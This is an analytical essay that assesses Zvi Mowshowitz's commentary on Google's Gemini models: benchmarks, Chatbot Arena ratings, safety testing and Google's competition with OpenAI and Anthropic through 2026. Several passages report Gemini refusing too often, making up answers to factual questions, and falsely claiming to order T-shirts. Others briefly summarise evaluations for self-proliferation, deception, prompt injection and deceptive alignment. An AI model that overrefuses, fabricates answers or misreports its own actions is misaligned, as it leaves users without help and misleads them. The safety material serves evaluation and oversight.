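Zvi wrote that the December report dealt "exclusively" with "mundane harm", meaning familiar problems such as hate speech or false information, and that this focus was correct because Gemini was "not yet breaking any scary new ground". "Exclusively" is inaccurate. The December version of *Gemini* includes cybersecurity and biological risk among the subjects of its impact assessments, and mentions "ongoing testing for dangerous capabilities such as potential biohazards, persuasion, and cybersecurity", without giving any results. The launch announcement also mentions research on autonomy. Zvi's description does fit the list of policies he quoted from the report, which runs from child safety to harassment.

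The only figures in the report's chapter on responsible deployment are about factual accuracy. Zvi thought the improvements did not sound very successful, "unless I am confusing what the numbers mean", which he probably was. Special training reduced Pro's rate of inaccurate answers on a set of factual questions from 7.9% to 3.4%. When a question had no valid answer, for example because it rested on a false premise, Pro admitted this 69% of the time, up from zero. These are large improvements, even though Pro still failed to acknowledge the problem in about three cases out of ten.

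Google published its findings on more serious dangers in the expanded report in 2024:

| Danger | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking exercises with access to a command line; finding flaws in source code | Ultra solved entry-level exercises; all models struggled with long ones and were poor at finding flaws |
| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Some successes, mixed overall |
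| Self-proliferation | Tasks involved in acquiring resources and self-improvement | Not close to success on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Noticing and changing the surrounding computer systems when there was an incentive to do so | Generally incapable without hints |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert ratings of answers to hostile questions; multiple-choice and other closed questions | Unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

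These results are weak evidence for Zvi's view that Gemini broke no scary new ground, which in December he could only have inferred from its general ability. The report's table gives no success rates and no level at which Google would have become worried, though the team promised details in a later paper. Google also did not name the outside groups or publish their findings. These groups could send Ultra questions and switch off some of its filters, but they could not examine the underlying model before safety training, so their tests provide little information about what someone could do with a stolen copy.

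### Training across several sites

Governments could also supervise a model while a company is training it, and Zvi's short remark in *AI #41* about Google's pods of chips concerns this kind of oversight. The December *Gemini* report explains that Google gave each pod its own copy of the model, divided among the pod's chips. The pods worked on different portions of the data and combined their results at every step, so the copies stayed the same. Google's network was fast enough for pods in different data centres to do this.

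President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters, but defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. The order also covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. A limit on total operations addresses Zvi's worry better. Google could easily have measured that total because a single program directed the whole training run. But a regulator would have to trust the company's figure or have the right to inspect its records.

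### A milder view in 2024

Zvi was less suspicious when he reviewed Google's next generation of models in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024). He still assumed that Google selected its benchmarks to some extent, but thought it was "at heart playing fair" because it had included most of the usual tests. Outsiders could also easily run those tests themselves, which they couldn't do with Ultra in December 2023. Some of the new benchmarks were private, and he called those a "trust us" situation.

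He was stricter about the safety chapter. He went through Google's list of attacks on the model, outside evaluations and internal checks, and asked of each, "Where are the results?" The report gave some of them later. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 56% of the intermediate steps in the self-proliferation tests, but no complete task. Google also reported that its models were highly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model will read, such as an email. Zvi gave the company credit for disclosing this. In the end he judged the testing robust for a model of this level and was "happy with what they did".

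He disliked Google's habit of using "safety" for everything from rude language to weapons. Google DeepMind had defended a broad approach that April in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), arguing that similar methods and institutions work for both established and emerging harms. That may be true of the methods, but using one word for both kinds of harm makes it easy to mistake a drop in rude answers for progress in preventing catastrophe.

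Google DeepMind had just published a separate plan for the more extreme dangers, presented on 17 May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Zvi noticed that Google was testing its models for persuasion although the framework set no threshold for it. He presumed that this was an oversight that Google would correct. In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) still omitted persuasion from its list of the framework's dangerous capabilities, which were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, machine learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

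## What did Zvi conclude about the race, and was he right?

Zvi ended *Gemini 1.0* by considering whether Google could catch OpenAI, and answered "Too soon to tell." He wrote that Google was certainly a long way from beating OpenAI, but that Gemini was "the first and only case where someone might be in the game". He thought that among other companies Anthropic had come closest, with Claude, which could take in longer texts.

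Zvi doubted the company more than the model. He thought Google's central problem was its size, not "wokeness". A giant company, he said, has many internal processes and centres of power that can slow or derail new work, and Google had particular trouble making practical products, combining different teams' work and giving everyone compatible incentives. It had plenty of talent and money, "but can they turn that into a product?" Zvi gave no examples, and he could have written most of this before the launch. Still, his argument implied that Google would build good models and then struggle to make products that people preferred, which later events could test.

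### Bard with Gemini Pro

Zvi expected Gemini Pro to be "a substantial upgrade to Bard", but did not know whether that would make Bard useful to people who already had ChatGPT and Claude. He thought it would be the best choice for some purposes, "when you mostly want information". Even before Gemini, Bard had been so good at helping his son with homework that Zvi sent him there instead of to ChatGPT. He also relayed the view of a user named Pete, who finally felt comfortable recommending Bard, though not as a full substitute for its rivals, because it worked with Gmail, YouTube and Maps.

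Zvi judged Pro "clearly behind GPT-4", and Google did not claim otherwise. Google's *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* compared Pro with the older GPT-3.5 and reported that Pro won on six of eight benchmarks. It also reported that outside raters in a blind evaluation preferred Bard to the other leading free chatbots. However, The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) said the December version of Pro did not beat GPT-3.5 on benchmarks.

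### What other commentators thought

People disagreed about how much the benchmark results mattered. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos about science and technology, wrote that Google seemed to have passed GPT-4 on "basically every benchmark", and wondered whether Ultra was the most powerful model in the world. A commentator Zvi identifies only as Simeon described Gemini as GPT-4 plus a bit more multimodality and "epsilon capabilities", meaning a negligible gain. Simeon thought Gemini might matter more as a product.

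Simeon's description fits the text scores better, since Ultra's average on the eight benchmarks Zvi used was only about one point higher than GPT-4's. Boeree had counted wins, so a half-point lead counted as much as a ten-point lead. But Simeon expected Gemini to matter as a product, and Zvi thought Google was weakest at products.

David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, wrote that if Gemini was only slightly better than GPT-4, this was slight evidence that progress with language models was not accelerating as many people had predicted. He was right to call the evidence slight, because many new models will be small improvements even in a period of rapid progress.

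Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, went further in *Hot take on Google's Gemini and GPT-4*. He wrote that GPT-4 was no longer unique, which was a huge problem for OpenAI at a time when the boardroom crisis had left many customers looking for a backup. Because Google had failed to "blow away" GPT-4 despite all its resources, and OpenAI had not produced GPT-5, he also asked whether language models were close to a plateau. On Twitter he added "Thoughts & prayers" for the investors who had bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $86 billion.

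Zvi joked in *Gemini 1.0* that Marcus had counted both Gemini's strength and its weakness against OpenAI.

The two points are compatible, though, and both depend on Gemini being about as good as GPT-4. If a rival sells an equally good model, OpenAI can't charge as much for its own. If the two best-funded laboratories have also hit a plateau at that level, the commercial problem is worse, because OpenAI can't escape the competition by releasing a much better model. Zvi's joke works better against Marcus's readiness to find bad news for OpenAI in any result. If Gemini had been far better than GPT-4, OpenAI would have lost its lead, and if it had been far worse, Marcus could have taken that as a sign of a plateau too.

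Marcus was premature on the commercial side. A customer who wanted a backup for GPT-4 in December could get only Pro, because Google had not yet released Ultra.

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee suggested that Ultra's lead might be small because Google had made mistakes or because the standard design of language models was nearing its limits. He guessed that simply making such models larger was bringing diminishing returns, and that further progress might need significant changes so that they could handle long, complex inputs and reason better about abstract concepts.

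### Did GPT-4 Turbo stay on top?

Zvi made one clear forecast in *Gemini 1.0*: on practical work with text, he still expected GPT-4 Turbo to be "atop the leaderboards". The best-known leaderboard of this kind was Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMSYS turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

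P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 64 points means winning about 59% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

On the day of Zvi's post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) published new ratings without Gemini. By late March 2024, the Arena had a Gemini Pro entry with more than 12,000 votes. Tom's Guide reproduced the table in *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*.

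| Model | 7 December 2023 | Late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | Not yet released | 1253 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November version | 1217 | 1251 |
| Gemini Pro | Not yet listed | 1203 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1201 | 1185 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1153 | 1158 |

GPT-4 Turbo was first in December and still first at the end of January, when a new version of Gemini Pro in Bard entered in second place. That version ranked ahead of both older GPT-4 models, so Zvi's remark that Pro was clearly behind GPT-4 was out of date within two months. The Decoder warned that the new entry had only about 3,000 votes, compared with up to 30,000 for the GPT-4 models. Tom's Guide pointed out that Gemini Pro also had the advantage of being able to search the web. Someone who asks about last week's news will prefer a model that can look it up, even if it is less capable.

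The Arena therefore supports Zvi's forecast. OpenAI held first place until March, when Anthropic took it. Claude 3 Opus led by only two points, which implies a nearly even chance of winning each matchup, and LMSYS ranked it joint first with two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. But the Arena didn't include Ultra, so its ratings can't show whether Ultra was better than GPT-4 Turbo.

They do show that the "only" in Zvi's verdict soon became wrong. His low opinion of Anthropic's chances was reasonable in December, when its newest model, Claude 2.1, had a rating of 1118 and would have beaten GPT-4 Turbo about 36% of the time. Less than four months later, Anthropic became the first company to take first place from OpenAI's GPT-4.

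### Ultra arrives

Zvi had also linked to a prediction market on whether Google would launch Bard Advanced, the paid service with Ultra, in January, but he gave no probability of his own. Willison (2024) dates the release to 8 February, so Google missed January by eight days but kept its promise of "early next year". At the same time, Google dropped the name Bard and sold the service as Gemini Advanced for $20 a month.

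Google had given Zvi early access, and he published his verdict in that week's issue of his newsletter. He thought the base model was better than GPT-4. He praised its code, explanations and answers to factual questions, and said it had become his default for most queries, ahead of ChatGPT. He planned to pay for both and was unsure which he would keep if he had to choose.

His reservations were mostly about what Google allowed the model to do. Gemini refused too often, and it tended to explain how to do a task when he wanted it done. He often asks models for probabilities, but Gemini would say it was unsure and decline to guess. It also lacked some of ChatGPT's options for customising answers, and its connections to other Google services were useful but made mistakes. He thought Gemini was great for ordinary users who were happy with what Google wanted them to do, but frustrating for anyone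 who wanted more control.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who studies how people use AI and takes no payment from AI companies, had tested the model for over a month. In One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced*, he called it "clearly a GPT-4 class model" and judged it roughly equivalent to GPT-4. He found GPT-4 better at using code and at hard verbal tasks, such as writing a sestina, a poem with a strict pattern of repeated words. Gemini was better at explanations and at combining text with images and search results.

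Some of Mollick's examples concern products, the area where Zvi had doubted Google most. Earlier versions of Bard could open a user's emails but got too many details wrong to be useful. With Ultra, the service could pick out important messages and draft replies, or look up a conference and plan the trip. It still invented some details in emails, sometimes failed to recognize that it could use Google Maps, and claimed to be ordering T-shirts for Mollick, which it could not do. When he used it as a tutor, it gave students too much help.

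Zvi and Mollick tested Ultra informally, and neither published scores. They agreed that it was at GPT-4's level, as the benchmarks had suggested, and differed only on whether it was slightly better. If Zvi's February impression was right, his December forecast about GPT-4 Turbo was a little too pessimistic about Google.

### Smarter models that Zvi rarely used

Over the next two years, Zvi's opinion of the intelligence of Google's models rose much more than his opinion of their usefulness. In May 2024 he wrote in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* that Google improved its models "incrementally and silently", and that anyone who had not used Gemini for months might be underestimating it. By August, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had taken first place in Chatbot Arena. OpenAI regained first place a day after Google mentioned its lead in a product keynote, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini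 off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024).

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a clearer success. Zvi named it the new leader in spring 2025, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* ("state of the art"). He recommended it for reasoning and "raw intelligence", but still preferred Claude for friendlier, more flexible conversation. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, reported in Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* that the model led Chatbot Arena by more than 40 points. New leaders there had usually barely beaten the old ones.

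In November 2025 Zvi recommended Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, for most questions with a right answer, but he titled his post *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. On a test of factual knowledge, the model answered 53% of the questions correctly, up from a previous best of 39%. For 88% of the questions it didn't get right, it made up an answer instead of replying that it didn't know, which comes to about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made up an answer for 51% of the questions it didn't get right.

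In the same post, Zvi essentially repeated his December 2023 argument about Google, even though he now thought it had the most intelligent model in the world. He wrote that Google had "overwhelming advantages" in data, customers, capital, talent and its own chips, and by all rights should win big. But it was also "a deeply dysfunctional corporation" that was afraid of legal and reputational risks, had an existing business to protect and couldn't move like a startup.

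Zvi reviewed the next version in early 2026, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The model scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31%, and it led several general rankings. Zvi paid for Google's most expensive subscription only because he wrote about AI full time, and said, "I almost never use it." Users he quoted complained that the model ignored instructions and that Google's servers kept returning errors after the launch. One compared the model to "a genius who struggles with office work". Two years earlier, Ultra had become Zvi's everyday assistant, although its advantage on benchmarks was much smaller, if it had one at all.

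### Google in late 2026

Google then released no new flagship for more than seven months, though it kept releasing Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that the flagship was still missing in September. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported, based on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees, that poor morale at Google DeepMind was contributing to the delays.

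On 5 August Google reorganised the laboratory. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, reported that Demis Hassabis no longer took part in day-to-day operations. They also reported that Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led the Gemini project together, were leaving to start a company with two other senior researchers.

Google recovered quickly. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company was giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Argon scored 53 on an index of nine evaluations, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 1 October, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model did less well in real use than its scores suggested, but Google disputed this.

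Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached first place on the index on 28 October with a score of 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Most people could not use it until 10 November. Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026) implies that its benchmark scores no longer led the industry by then, calling them "then-industry leading". A few days later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon ranked third with 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). On programming tasks, long a weak area for Google, it performed about as well as Fable 5.2 at less than half the cost per task.

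Google also trailed OpenAI in users in late 2025, when The Information reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini. The gap in weekly users was larger than 150 million, because Gemini's monthly count included people who didn't use it every week.

### Was there a plateau?

Language models kept improving past GPT-4's level. Google's progress in 2026 is enough to show this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on the index, and Neon scored 61 about nine months later. Index points do not measure intelligence in equal steps, but such a large rise does not look like a plateau.

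That leaves the question of why Ultra finished so close to GPT-4. In a footnote to his One Useful Thing review, Mollick listed four possible reasons:

1. Models like GPT-4 are about as good as the technology can get.
2. Google trained Gemini until it could compete with GPT-4 and stopped there, with better models to follow.
3. OpenAI has a secret that nobody else can copy.
4. The similar results are a coincidence.

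Mollick thought the second was the most likely, but wasn't sure. Zvi had considered similar explanations in his newsletter a week after the launch, and thought several were partly true. He thought OpenAI clearly knew something important, since other companies had struggled to match even GPT-3.5, and that progress might also be getting harder. But he did not believe in a coincidence. He suspected that Google had used scaling laws to predict when Gemini would pass GPT-4, and presented the model as soon as it did.

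Later models rule out the first explanation, and Claude 3 Opus is strong evidence against the third, at least for reaching GPT-4's level. Of the other two, a deliberate target is more plausible, because Google had an obvious commercial reason to announce a model once it could claim to have beaten GPT-4. Google has not confirmed this.

Lee's guess has held up better than Marcus's question, because Lee named the missing abilities. Within months, Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle much longer inputs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 followed later in 2024. It is less clear that Lee was right about diminishing returns from larger models. In November 2025, Vinyals attributed the improvement in Gemini 3 partly to better pre-training and said there were "No walls in sight". But he was promoting his own model, and better pre-training can mean better data and methods as well as greater size.

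### Was Zvi right about the company?

Google's delays in 2026 seem to fit Zvi's description of the company. Siegler quotes a report in which two former employees said that competing factions had slowed Google's work on AI coding, even though co-founder Sergey Brin wanted to move faster. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the Android team were each building coding tools for developers. This is an example of the trouble with combining teams, which Zvi had mentioned without giving examples.

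But his diagnosis doesn't explain Google's successes. Five Google models led a major ranking between August 2024 and October 2026, the first only eight months after he said the company was "a long way" from beating OpenAI. Hundreds of millions of people a month were also using Gemini by late 2025, so Google can turn its research into a product. It has had more trouble keeping a lead, and Zvi's explanation for that is only one of several. Low morale and the loss of senior researchers could have delayed the 2026 flagship at a much smaller company too. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept taking first place from each other.
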